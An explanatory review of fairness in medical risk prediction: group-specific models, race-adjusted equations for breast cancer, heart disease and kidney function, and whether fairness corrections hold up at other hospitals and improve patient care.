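The team tested the method on two large American datasets. In the first, the original model correctly predicted 61% of deaths in hospital overall, but 50% among Black patients and 51% among patients aged 90 or over. The new method raised this share, known as sensitivity, to 66% among patients aged 90 or over, a relative increase of 29%. Across four groups, the relative increase in sensitivity for deaths in hospital ranged from 6% to 38%.

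The second dataset included 199,000 training records of people with breast cancer, and the task was to predict who would die within five years. For Asian patients, the model tuned for them had a sensitivity of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the original model, 0.58 for the one tuned for Hispanic patients and 0.55 for the one tuned for Black patients. For patients in their forties, sensitivity rose from 0.58 to 0.75.

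Across these and two other tasks, the model tuned for a group had the highest sensitivity for that group in 16 of 24 comparisons. Each comparison involved four models, so chance alone would give about six.

A model can become more sensitive without ranking patients better. Copying the records of patients who died makes death look more common in the group. This raises the model's predicted risks, so it flags more people. For patients under 30, balanced accuracy fell because the new model wrongly flagged more survivors.

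Lowering the threshold might have had much the same effect as adding the copies. Afrose and colleagues reject this possibility because their method caught 163% more deaths among Black patients than the original model did with a threshold set for Black patients. But they chose that threshold to balance different kinds of error rather than to catch more deaths. Their figures imply that the original model caught at most 26% of deaths among Black patients with that threshold, about half as many as with the shared one. They did not report how many deaths the original model would catch if it flagged as many Black patients as the new one.

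In the hospital mortality task, the model tuned for Black patients also had the highest sensitivity for Hispanic and Asian patients, even though those groups had their own models. This is probably because the task's 17 inputs did not include race or age, so the deaths the developer copied to tune the model for one group affected predictions for everyone. The breast cancer task did include race and age as inputs, and each group's own model had the highest sensitivity for that group in five of the six groups, compared with three of six in the mortality task.

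Afrose and colleagues also trained models on one group's records alone. These models did worse than the original on almost every measure, which the researchers attribute to the small samples.

### Heart scans from six ethnic groups

In *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis* (2021), Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues tested group-specific models that outline the heart on MRI scans. They used scans of 5,903 people, about 80% of them White, from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They trained a model on everyone, then fine-tuned a copy for each ethnic group.

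They compared this with two ways of balancing the data. One kept all the scans but showed the model equal numbers from each group in every training batch. The other used a much smaller dataset of 87 people from each group. The table gives the overlap between the model's outlines and those drawn by experts, where 100% is a perfect match. The White figures after the first row are calculated from the published averages.

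| Method | White | Mixed | Asian | Black | Chinese | Other | Standard deviation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shared model | 93.5 | 84.5 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 3.25 |
| Shared model, balanced batches | 90.9 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 93.5 | 1.22 |
| Group-specific models | 91.1 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 0.89 |
| Shared model, small balanced dataset | 79.3 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 80.7 | 0.65 |

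The researchers judged the group-specific models the fairest of their remedies because these models' results varied least between groups. But the shared model with balanced batches gave better results for all five minority groups, and a hospital could use it without knowing a patient's ethnicity. Using the small balanced dataset led to the smallest differences between groups, but it made the results worse for every group.

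Both better methods lowered the score for White people by about 2.5 percentage points. A shortage of data cannot explain the drop for the group-specific models, since the White model had about 80% of the fine-tuning scans. The results for minority groups are also uncertain. If the random split was typical, the smallest group had only about ten people in the test set. The paper also gives two different original scores for Chinese people, 83.8 and 87.6.

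Puyol-Antón and colleagues blame the unequal numbers of people from each racial group, partly because the dataset had similar numbers of men and women and the model worked equally well for both. The imbalance does not explain what differs between the groups' scans, or why training on White people's hearts is not enough to outline other people's. Researchers have since investigated the causes, and *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) examines possible remedies.

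### How often do separate models help?

Chen and colleagues report that in preliminary tests, separate models increased the error in both groups because each model was trained on fewer people. They give no figures. Separate models also had no consistent advantage in the large 2022 comparisons of retraining methods.

Suriyakumar and colleagues had more success. They trained separate logistic regressions for groups defined by age and sex, or by age and HIV status, and compared them with a shared model that did not use those characteristics. The table shows how much the error rate fell, in percentage points. A negative number means it rose.

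| Dataset | Patients | All patients | Group that gained most | Group that did worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, Boston hospital | 25,366 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |
| Intensive care, by HIV status and age | 7,797 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |
| Heart patients, Boston hospital | 5,289 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Heart patients, several hospitals | 1,341 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
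| Heart disease | 181 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |

Separate models reduced the overall error in five of six datasets, but in every dataset at least one group did not benefit. The losses were smallest in two of the larger datasets, as expected from the trade-off between fit and sample size. The HIV dataset is an exception, probably because few of its patients had HIV. Some of the changes involve very few patients. The heart disease test set had about 36 patients in four groups, so a change of ten percentage points in one group is about one patient. The researchers also evened out the outcome rates between groups beforehand, so the results might differ in ordinary hospital records.

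Adding sex and age to a shared model was no safer. In the sleep apnea data, this lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4% but raised the error for women over 60 and men under 30. The increases amount to about three more women and one more man misclassified, though the researchers report that the pattern also appeared in the test data.

### Tests that a group-specific model should pass

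Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions. On new patients from a group, the group's model should be at least as accurate as:

- a shared model that does not use group membership
- the model for any other group.

The first condition protects patients from a tailored model that is worse than the ordinary one. The second checks whether the tailoring suits the group it was meant for. In the hospital mortality task, the models that Afrose and colleagues tuned for Hispanic and Asian patients fail the second condition on sensitivity, because the model tuned for Black patients correctly predicted more of the deaths in each of these groups than the group's own model did.

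Suriyakumar and colleagues applied both conditions to a model that predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race lowered the error rate by 1.4 percentage points overall but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men recorded as neither Black nor White. The error rate for this last group would have been 5.6 points lower if the men had reported a different race.

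The researchers propose giving each group whichever model works best for it: the shared model without group information, the shared model with that information, or a separate model. The largest gain was for Black women. The shared model with sex and race was wrong for 55.5% of them, and a separate model reduced the error rate by 33 or 37 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). This gain is probably exaggerated. If about 9% of the patients were Black, as in the same Boston hospital's wider records, the test set included only about 20 Black women. The researchers also used the same patients to choose the best model and to measure the gain.

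A developer should choose the model on one set of group members and test it on another. Both models make predictions for the same patients, so only patients for whom their predictions differ can show which model is better. Suppose that, among 300 test patients, the new model corrects 30 of the old model's errors and makes 15 new ones. The error rate falls by five percentage points, and McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, gives a P value of about 0.03. With 120 patients, the same improvement would mean 12 corrections and six new errors, and the P value would be about 0.16.

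Testing six groups requires six comparisons with the shared model and 30 with other groups' models, so some differences will look significant by chance. Developers need to decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest not collecting sensitive information, such as HIV status, unless it clearly improves predictions.

A group-specific model should also have to outperform simpler fixes to the shared model, such as a new threshold, recalibration or balanced batches. A higher AUC for the group is stronger evidence that the group needed its own model than higher sensitivity is, because a new threshold alone can raise sensitivity.

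*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) uses a test of this kind to decide when to update a model. Anyone can propose a group and a specialist model meant to work better for it. The developer checks the proposal on data kept out of training and, if it passes, uses the specialist for that group and the existing model for everyone else.

Groups overlap, so a specialist model for women could make predictions worse for people over 80, even if an earlier specialist model had improved them. In that case, the method returns people over 80 to the version that worked better for them. Once the developer has accepted an improvement for a group, later changes should raise that group's error very little, if at all.

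Each accepted proposal also lowers the overall error rate. If a group makes up 5% of patients and its error rate falls by 0.04, the overall error rate falls by 0.002. If every proposal must lower the overall error rate by at least that much, the developer can accept no more than 500, because an error rate cannot start above 1 or fall below 0.

The guarantee covers only patients like those in the dataset. If a hospital's records leave out the sickest members of a group, a specialist model could pass the check and still predict poorly for those patients. The method also can't find an improvement that depends on a missing measurement. But if many people try to improve predictions for a group and fail, that is evidence that the group needs better data rather than another model. Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on census data and in an undergraduate class, not on medical records.

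### Mixed, unknown and wrongly recorded membership

A hospital can use a group-specific model only if it knows which group each patient belongs to. Dwork and colleagues concede that their method oversimplifies this, since group membership can be hidden and the definition of a group can be ambiguous. A person with one Black and one White parent might have a predicted risk of 22% under one model and 12% under another. If doctors treat patients whose risk is at least 20%, that person's treatment would depend on which race was recorded.

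Wrong records can also cancel the benefit of a good model. Suppose a group's model reduces the error rate by 4 percentage points for real members but raises it by 12 for people the hospital assigned to the group by mistake. If 10% of the assignments are wrong, the average improvement falls from 4 points to 2.4. If 25% are wrong, there is no improvement. Even when the average error rate falls, the wrongly assigned patients are worse off than with the shared model.

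The definition of a group can also differ between training and use. Gao and Cui assigned most of their patients to groups by genetic ancestry, but a clinic is more likely to have the patient's own description, which may not match genetic ancestry. For patients whose group is unknown, it is simplest to use the shared model, but the hospital then has to maintain and test that model as well.

Smaller groups can describe patients more precisely, but they soon become too small to learn from. Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, suggest building separate models for different groups of surgical patients but did not build any. Their shared model predicted moderate or severe pain for every patient under 40, which was wrong for 19% of them. This group has nearly 1,900 patients and might be large enough for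 its own model. By the 20/n rule, the performance loss from separation would be about 0.009.

Non-English-speaking women made up 0.86% of the 14,263 patients, or about 123 people. The same rule gives a penalty of about 0.16 for training a model on them alone, so a separate model would make sense only if their pattern was very different from everyone else's.

Patients may also decline to say which group they belong to. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that people have a reason to answer truthfully only if the answer gets them a better prediction. A model that fails either of the two conditions gives some patients a reason to withhold their group or report a different one. The researchers recommend using race in a model only when there is evidence that it improves predictions. Hospitals still need to record race to check how well a model works for each group, and they should tell patients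 if that is the only purpose.

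## What has medicine learned from risk equations made for particular groups?

Doctors used separate risk equations for different groups long before hospitals adopted machine learning. The equations have few inputs, and researchers have tested several of them on tens of thousands of people. For breast cancer, models made for Black women corrected underestimates of their risk, but the models are only slightly better than chance at telling which women will get cancer. For heart disease, American guidelines have instead replaced race-specific equations with ones that don't use race.

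### Breast cancer models for Black women

The Gail model estimates a woman's risk of invasive breast cancer over the next five years. Its inputs include her age, her age at her first period and first birth, past breast biopsies, and whether her mother or sisters have had the disease. Researchers have used a cutoff of about 1.66% to decide who can join trials of preventive drugs. *Social factors matter in cancer risk and survivorship* reports that researchers originally validated the model only in White women, and that its low estimates for Black women kept doctors from discussing those trials with them.

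Researchers build this kind of model in three steps:

1. They compare women with and without breast cancer to find how much each risk factor multiplies the risk.
2. They take the cancer rate from national statistics and subtract the share of cancers due to those factors, which leaves the risk of a woman who has none of them.
3. They multiply that baseline by the effect of a woman's own risk factors, then allow for the chance that she dies of something else first.

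Suppose 1.5% of women of a certain age develop breast cancer within five years, and the risk factors account for 20% of these cancers. A woman with none of these factors therefore has a risk of 1.2%. If another woman's factors multiply her risk by 1.5, her risk is 1.8%, which is above the cutoff.

This design needs much less data from a group than a separate machine-learning model does, because national statistics supply the baseline and the study has to estimate only a few multipliers. But for Black women, the Gail model used the multipliers for White women. The National Cancer Institute's *More Accurate Method of Estimating Invasive Breast Cancer Risk* (2007) explains that there were too few data from Black women to estimate separate multipliers, and that the model's online version warned Black women that their results might be inaccurate.

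Adams-Campbell, Makambi and colleagues (2007), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the gail model in the black women's health study*, tested the Gail model on 725 Black women who developed breast cancer and 725 who did not. At a risk cutoff of 1.7%, the original model flagged 17.9% of the women who developed cancer, while a version revised for Black women flagged only 4.1%. Most younger women would fall below this cutoff even with a perfectly calibrated model, so the low sensitivity does not prove that the predicted risks were too low. But the comparison shows that a model adapted to a group can work worse for its members than the original.

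Gail, Costantino and colleagues (2007), in *Projecting individualized absolute invasive breast cancer risk in African American women*, then estimated new multipliers from 1,607 Black women with breast cancer and 1,647 without. They called the result the CARE model, after the study that supplied the data. In a separate group of 14,059 Black women aged 50 to 79, it predicted 323 cancers, and 350 occurred. Among 20,278 Black women screened for a prevention trial, it put 30.3% above the cutoff, compared with 14.5% for the Gail model. However, it was worse than the Gail model at ranking women by risk.

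The CARE model left out a woman's age when she had her first child, which had not improved predictions in the study. In *Validation of a breast cancer risk prediction model in African American women*, Boggs, Rosenberg and colleagues later found that the model predicted only 73% of the cancers that occurred among women who had their first child at 25 or older, compared with 99% among those who had their first child earlier.

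A possible reason appears in Stenger (2021), *Development of a Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model for Black Women*, a report on a newer model. A late first birth raised the risk of tumors that have estrogen receptors but not of tumors that lack them, which make up a larger share of breast cancers in Black women than in other American women. The overall effect of a late first birth would therefore be weaker in Black women and easier to miss in a study of this size.

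Palmer, Zirpoli and colleagues (2021) present the newer model in *A Validated Risk Prediction Model for Breast Cancer in US Black Women*. They combined data from three studies, covering 3,468 Black women with breast cancer and 3,578 without it, and added predictors such as breastfeeding and long-term use of oral contraceptives. They tested the model in the Black Women's Health Study, which has followed 59,000 women since 1995. An earlier model, described in The ASCO Post's *New Model Provides Improved Prediction of Breast Cancer Risk*, was both developed and tested in that study.

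| Model, tested in the Black Women's Health Study | Predicted cancers ÷ observed cancers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CARE (36,713 women) | 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.59, depending on age |
| Earlier Black Women's Health Study model | 0.96 | 0.62 under age 50, 0.56 at 50 or over |
| Palmer and colleagues (51,798 women) | 1.01 | 0.58 overall, 0.63 under age 40 |

Calibration improved to nearly perfect, while the AUC barely changed. Small improvements in calibration can affect many women because typical risks are close to the 1.66% cutoff. The earlier Black Women's Health Study model put about 32% of women aged 50 or over above that cutoff, while the CARE model put 7.3% above it.

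*Addition of polygenic risk score to a risk calculator* (Zirpoli, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2024) shows how little an AUC of 0.58 helps with individual decisions. A recalibrated version of Palmer and colleagues' model put 33% of the 922 women who developed cancer above the cutoff, but also 30% of women of the same age who did not. Palmer and colleagues point out that similar models for White women rank risk about as poorly, so the new model gave Black women predictions about as good as those White women already had.

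Better ranking required new information. When Zirpoli and colleagues added a polygenic (genetic risk) score, the AUC rose from 0.577 to 0.623. The combined model put 37% of the women who developed cancer above the cutoff, and 28% of those who did not. Earlier attempts to make such a score for women of African ancestry had failed. The successful one used data from nearly 10,000 women of African ancestry with breast cancer and gave some weight to a score developed in women of European ancestry. The group benefited from both its own data and other people's, as with the partly weighted records that Dwork and colleagues describe.

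Mammograms may contain even more information about risk. *External Validation of a Mammography-Derived AI-Based Risk Model* (2022) tested an AI model that used the images. In Black women, the model had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.48 for the Gail model. However, the test included only 80 Black women with cancer, and the AI model predicted risk over two years rather than five, which may be easier if some tumors are already present.

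*Validation of Breast Cancer Risk Models by Race/Ethnicity* (McCarthy, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared four widely used models in 122,556 women who had mammograms. The AUC in Black women ranged from 0.61 to 0.64, and no model's AUC differed significantly between Black and White women. At least two of the models use race or ethnicity as an input, so this result does not show that one equation suits everyone. The AUCs are higher than those Palmer and colleagues reported, partly because Palmer and colleagues removed the effect of age.

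### Heart disease equations with and without race

From 2013, American heart associations recommended the Pooled Cohort Equations for estimating a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The four equations were for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. Doctors generally recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a risk of 7.5% or more. Critics objected that the equations overestimated risk, left out kidney disease and used race.

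In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024) developed the replacement equations using data from 3,281,919 adults and tested them on another 3,330,085. The new equations add kidney function, are still separate for men and women, and leave out race. Their AUC for predicting all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, was 0.79 in women and 0.76 in men.

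The developers combined Black and White adults even though they had enough data to fit separate equations with almost no loss of precision. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that 13% of the people in the development data, or more than 400,000, were Black. The developers removed race because it is a social category and an imprecise stand-in for genes, behavior and the effects of racism, as Diao, Shi and colleagues explain in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*.

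Diao and colleagues also give each group's calibration slope, which compares observed risks with predicted ones. A slope above 1 means that more people had heart attacks or strokes than the equations predicted.

| Equations | Slope, Black adults | Slope, White adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| PREVENT | 1.26 | 1.06 |

The old equations predicted nearly twice the true risk for both groups. PREVENT is much closer for both, but its predictions are too low for Black adults. If PREVENT predicts a 4% risk for a Black adult, the slope implies a true risk of about 5%. Results from other tests differ on how serious this is. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* describes a test on more than 361,000 patients in which PREVENT was well calibrated across racial and ethnic groups. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*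 (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) cites another in which PREVENT underestimated risk for White, Black and Hispanic people.

In 2021, Segar and colleagues reported that separate machine-learning models for Black and White adults predicted heart failure better than a shared model with race as an input. They trained the two separate models on different community studies, so some of what each model learned may reflect the study rather than the group. Better inputs might also help. Hammond, Everitt and Khan (2022) note in *New strategies and therapies for the prevention of heart failure* that the traditional risk factors in a standard model account for only half of a person's lifetime risk.

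### Who gains and loses treatment

Because PREVENT predicts lower risks, using it with the old treatment thresholds would have made millions of people ineligible for drugs. Diao and colleagues estimated the effect from a national survey of 7,765 adults. The table shows the share of adults aged 30 to 79 who were already taking a statin or would qualify for one.

| Group | Pooled Cohort Equations | PREVENT, same threshold |
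|---|---|---|
| Women | 37.1% | 32.5% |
| Men | 50.7% | 39.8% |
| Black adults | 49.1% | 39.2% |
| White adults | 44.9% | 36.9% |
| Hispanic adults | 35.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian adults | 36.6% | 30.0% |

In total, the number of people taking or qualifying for statins would have fallen by 14.3 million, and the number for blood pressure drugs by 2.6 million. Diao and colleagues projected 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years, but also 57,800 fewer cases of diabetes, which statins can cause.

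They projected that the extra heart attacks and strokes would affect similar shares of Black adults (0.062%) and White adults (0.065%), but they calculated these figures from PREVENT's own predicted risks. If the slopes above are right, the true figures would be closer to 0.078% and 0.069%, so Black adults would be affected more.

The guidelines have since lowered the thresholds. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarizes the 2026 American cholesterol guideline, which replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT. The guideline recommends a statin at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and considers one reasonable from 3%, after a discussion between doctor and patient. It also allows a statin for some people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% but whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), the thresholds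 changed mainly because the benefits of statins outweighed the harms in trials at risks of about 3% or more.

As a result, more adults now qualify for statins. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports an increase of nearly 25 million, mostly because of the 30-year rule. The 2025 blood pressure guideline also uses PREVENT, with a threshold of 7.5% for all cardiovascular disease. *Shifting Thresholds* found that the guideline slightly increased the number of people eligible for treatment.

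The increase in statin eligibility may not be equal across groups. Wright and colleagues studied 36,430 patients at a Tennessee health system who were not taking statins. Switching from the old equations with a 7.5% risk threshold to PREVENT with a 3% threshold raised eligibility by 27.5% overall and by 32.7% among White patients, but lowered it by 4.7% among Black patients. Eligibility rose by 53.7% among women and 5.0% among men. The comparison does not include the 30-year rule, which could change the result for younger Black adults.

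Part of the difference by race may be a fair correction, since the old equations overestimated everyone's risk. But if PREVENT underestimates risk for Black adults, some who lose eligibility have the same true risk as White adults who keep it. Wright and colleagues add that eligible Black patients were already less likely than eligible White patients to take a statin.

### The dispute over race

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones made a widely cited case against race adjustment in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020). Critics like them argue that race is a poor stand-in for the things that affect health, such as ancestry, exposure to harmful conditions and access to care. Two people who identify as Black may differ in all of these. Critics also argue that building race into an equation makes disparities look natural. If Black patients die more often after an operation because they tend to go to worse hospitals,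 an equation that includes race would predict a high risk even for a Black patient at an excellent hospital, and the surgeon might decide not to operate.

*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes the usual example, kidney function, which doctors estimate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A common formula raised the result by about 16% for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle and therefore more creatinine. A result of 18 became about 21, which made the patient's kidneys look healthier. The adjustment delayed diagnoses and made Black patients wait longer to qualify for a transplant.

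Defenders of race adjustment reply that leaving race out can also misstate risk, as leaving out sex did in the earlier example. Underestimating risk harms the higher-risk group when a high score leads to more care, such as a statin or cancer screening. When a high score leads a surgeon not to operate, the same group may be better off without the adjustment. Whether race adjustment helps Black patients therefore depends on its accuracy and on what doctors do with the result.

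### Race adjustment and family history

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, describe a case in which adjusting for race helped. They used data from a study of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history, although they developed the cancer slightly more often.

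The researchers built one model without race and another in which Black participants could have a different baseline risk and the effect of family history could differ by race. The table shows the odds of cancer for otherwise similar people, relative to the group set at 1.00 in each model.

| Participant | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no recorded family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
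| White, recorded family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no recorded family history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, recorded family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race treated a missing family history as equally strong evidence of lower risk for everyone. With race included, the model gave weight to a recorded history for White participants but almost none for Black participants. This change made the predicted risks better calibrated for both groups. The share of Black participants in the top half of predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more of them would be offered screening if doctors used the score. Ranking hardly improved, with the AUC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

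Zink and colleagues attribute much of the difference to poorer recording of Black participants' family history, but missed histories alone cannot explain it. Suppose 12% of Black participants had a family history, rather than the recorded 6%, and that a history multiplied the odds by 1.74, as it did for White participants. People with unrecorded histories would make up only about 6% of those with no recorded history, so they would raise that group's risk only slightly. The measured odds ratio would fall from 1.74 to about 1.66, but the researchers found 0.98 (95% interval 0.72 to 1.29).

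Some recorded histories would also have to be wrong, for instance because a relative had a different cancer, or family history would have to matter less for another reason. The researchers acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting could contribute, and their results held when they coded the answers differently. Including race in the model also did more than correct for family history. Black participants without a recorded family history had 38% higher odds than similar White participants, a difference the researchers link to factors including screening, access to care and the environment. Better family records would probably not remove all of it.

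### When measured causes can replace the group label

A developer can replace race in a risk equation with measured causes of the difference in risk between groups if those inputs fully account for the difference. To test this, the developer adds the inputs, removes race and checks calibration for each group on new patients. If the predictions are well calibrated for both groups, race is no longer needed for that purpose. If they are not, the inputs still leave out something that contributes to the difference.

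PREVENT's developers tried this with a social deprivation index, which scores patients by zip code. Adding the index and two laboratory tests raised the AUC by only about 0.005. In Wright and colleagues' data, the index lowered predicted risks for non-Black patients but not for Black patients, which narrowed the gap in eligibility without closing it. The index is crude because rich and poor people in the same area get the same score.

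Information about individual patients may work better, but there is little evidence so far. *Social Determinants of Health Data Improve the Prediction of Cardiac Outcomes* tested separate machine-learning models for predicting heart problems in women with breast cancer. Adding social data raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.75 for 765 Black patients and left it at 0.79 for 3,321 White patients. The paper reports the increase as significant, but the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. In the study by Zink and colleagues, family history still predicted cancer differently in the two groups after the researchers added education, household income and insurance.

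A race label is easier to replace when a single measurable factor explains its effect. If muscle mass were the reason creatinine levels differ, doctors could measure muscle or use a test that does not depend on it. The polygenic score for breast cancer is a partial example, because it varies among Black women instead of giving them all the same adjustment. It still depends on genetic data from women of African ancestry, so researchers need to recruit members of each group even if the equation leaves out race.

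Until the causes can be measured, a health system can use the label alongside the causes it already measures. Britain's QRISK3, which predicts heart disease, uses both self-reported ethnicity and a measure of local deprivation. Broad labels can still hide differences. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (2026) tested PREVENT on 542,848 adults and found that it worked well for Asian Americans overall, but not equally well for each Asian ethnic group. Adding "Asian" as an input would give all those groups the same correction.

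## Does a narrower gap last in new hospitals and lead to better care?

A performance gap that narrows on a test set may not stay narrow at other hospitals, and narrowing it may not make patients healthier. Many studies report narrower gaps on test sets, but far fewer check whether the gaps stay narrow at another hospital, and even fewer follow patients' health. The closest evidence on health comes from a trial of new thresholds for diagnosing heart attacks, not of an AI model. The thresholds identified many more women with heart damage, but the women's outcomes did not measurably improve.

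### Corrections that fail at other hospitals

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to identify an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or no finding. Some models used ordinary training, and the rest used one of five alternatives, including oversampling, group DRO and adversarial training. The team then tested the models on five other X-ray datasets, including PadChest and datasets from Stanford and the NIH.

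Gaps in missed disease were measured using one threshold for all patients. With ordinary training, the gap between adults under 40 and those over 80 was as large as 30 percentage points. In a smaller experiment with eye photographs, the gap between two age groups was 43 points. In skin photographs, the gaps were below 2 points.

The researchers also measured how much each model had learned about patients' age, sex and race. They froze the model's internal representation and trained a second, simple model to predict the patient's group from it. Models whose representations allowed more accurate predictions tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex in the collapsed lung task. The researchers take this as a sign that models use these characteristics as shortcuts, though they acknowledge that a model may encode a characteristic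 without using it.

On new images from the Boston hospital, the ordinary model for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. But in the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in how often they missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration error, with a correlation of −0.85 for age.

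Models that ranked patients well in Boston, as measured by AUC, usually did so at other hospitals, but the gaps between groups were much less predictable. The researchers compared gaps in Boston with gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic. In eight of them, models with smaller gaps in Boston clearly tended to have smaller gaps elsewhere. The link was weak in three and reversed in five, where choosing the fairest model in Boston would tend to mean choosing a less fair one for other hospitals.

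A simple formula explains how a closed gap can reopen:

gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + change in group A's error rate − change in group B's error rate

One model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between women and men there. On the Boston images, the share of ill patients it labeled "no finding" rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points. A correction based on the Stanford gap could not have prevented this, because that gap was already close to zero.

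Shortcuts such as chest drains may explain why moving a model to a new hospital affects groups differently. Olesen and colleagues found a sex difference in drains among NIH patients with a collapsed lung but not among those at Stanford, so a correction for the NIH pattern would be wrong at Stanford. Thresholds may also contribute. Yang, Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold for each dataset to balance precision and sensitivity, and the threshold that does this best depends on how common the disease is. A gap could therefore change even if the model ranked patients equally well at both hospitals.

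The team proposes a rule for developers who have no data from the hospitals where a model will be used. The developer first discards any model whose overall AUC is more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model, then keeps the remaining model whose internal representation contains the least information about the patient's group. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and characteristic, this rule left smaller gaps on average than keeping the model with the smallest gap in the original data. Adversarial training produced the smallest gaps of the six training methods.

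The evidence for this rule is weaker than the reported P value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests, because the researchers probably ran the test on bootstrap resamples. Only the Boston and Stanford datasets recorded race, so the results for race depend on a single outside hospital. The rule also aims for a small gap, which can be reached by lowering performance for the better-served groups. When true risk differs between groups, as breast cancer risk does between the sexes, the researchers advise against removing all information about group membership.

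The 2026 studies by Lotfinia and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues also found that results for patient groups vary between hospitals, but neither tested whether a correction made at one hospital still works at another. A hospital that buys a "fair" model therefore needs to test it on its own patients.

### A lower heart attack threshold for women

Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Many hospitals use one threshold for everyone, although the upper limit of the normal range is about twice as high in men as in women. A woman's level can therefore be abnormally high for a woman but still below the shared threshold. Giving women a lower threshold is much like giving a group its own cutoff on a model's predicted risks.

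The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a joint statement by international heart associations, explains that doctors set the troponin threshold at the level that 99% of healthy people fall below. They can't set it by checking which level best identifies heart attacks, because no definitive test for a heart attack is independent of troponin.

*High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 1,126 patients with suspected heart attacks. The results suggested that a more sensitive test with separate thresholds for women and men might double the number of women diagnosed. The same research group then ran High-STEACS, a randomized trial at ten Scottish hospitals. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*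 (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) reports the trial's results for 22,562 women and 25,720 men.

Each hospital began with an older test and a single threshold of 40 or 50 nanograms per liter for both women and men. After at least six months, the researchers randomly assigned hospitals to switch early or late to a more sensitive test, with thresholds of 16 for women and 34 for men. Laboratories ran both tests on every patient throughout, but doctors saw only the old result before the switch and only the new one after. The researchers could therefore tell which patients only the new test would identify, including those who came before the switch.

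The new test and thresholds increased the number of women found to have signs of heart damage by 42%, from 3,521 to 4,991, and the number of men by 6%, from 5,068 to 5,369. After the change, the test identified heart damage in 22% of women and 21% of men. The table shows what happened to these patients before and after their hospitals switched.

| Patients with heart damage | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
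|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) | 18% | 26% | 38% | 46% |
| Had a stent or bypass surgery | 10% | 15% | 26% | 34% |
| Started two drugs against blood clots | 22% | 26% | 36% | 43% |
| Started a statin | 11% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year | 18% | 17% | 18% | 15% |

More women and more men received each treatment after the switch. The new thresholds identified few additional men, so part of the increase probably reflects a general change in care over those years. The gap between the sexes stayed at about 20 percentage points for angiograms and grew from 16 to 19 points for stents and bypass surgery.

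After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the rate of further heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths was 1.11 times its earlier level in women (95% interval 0.92 to 1.33) and 0.85 times its earlier level in men (0.71 to 1.01). Neither change was statistically significant.

### Why better detection may not change care

Doctors reviewed the records of 1,270 of the additional women and found that 401 had had the usual kind of heart attack, in which a clot blocks an artery. More than half had heart damage that did not come from a heart attack. There are no randomized trials to guide the treatment of such patients with heart attack drugs, so for these women a positive test did not point to a treatment known to work.

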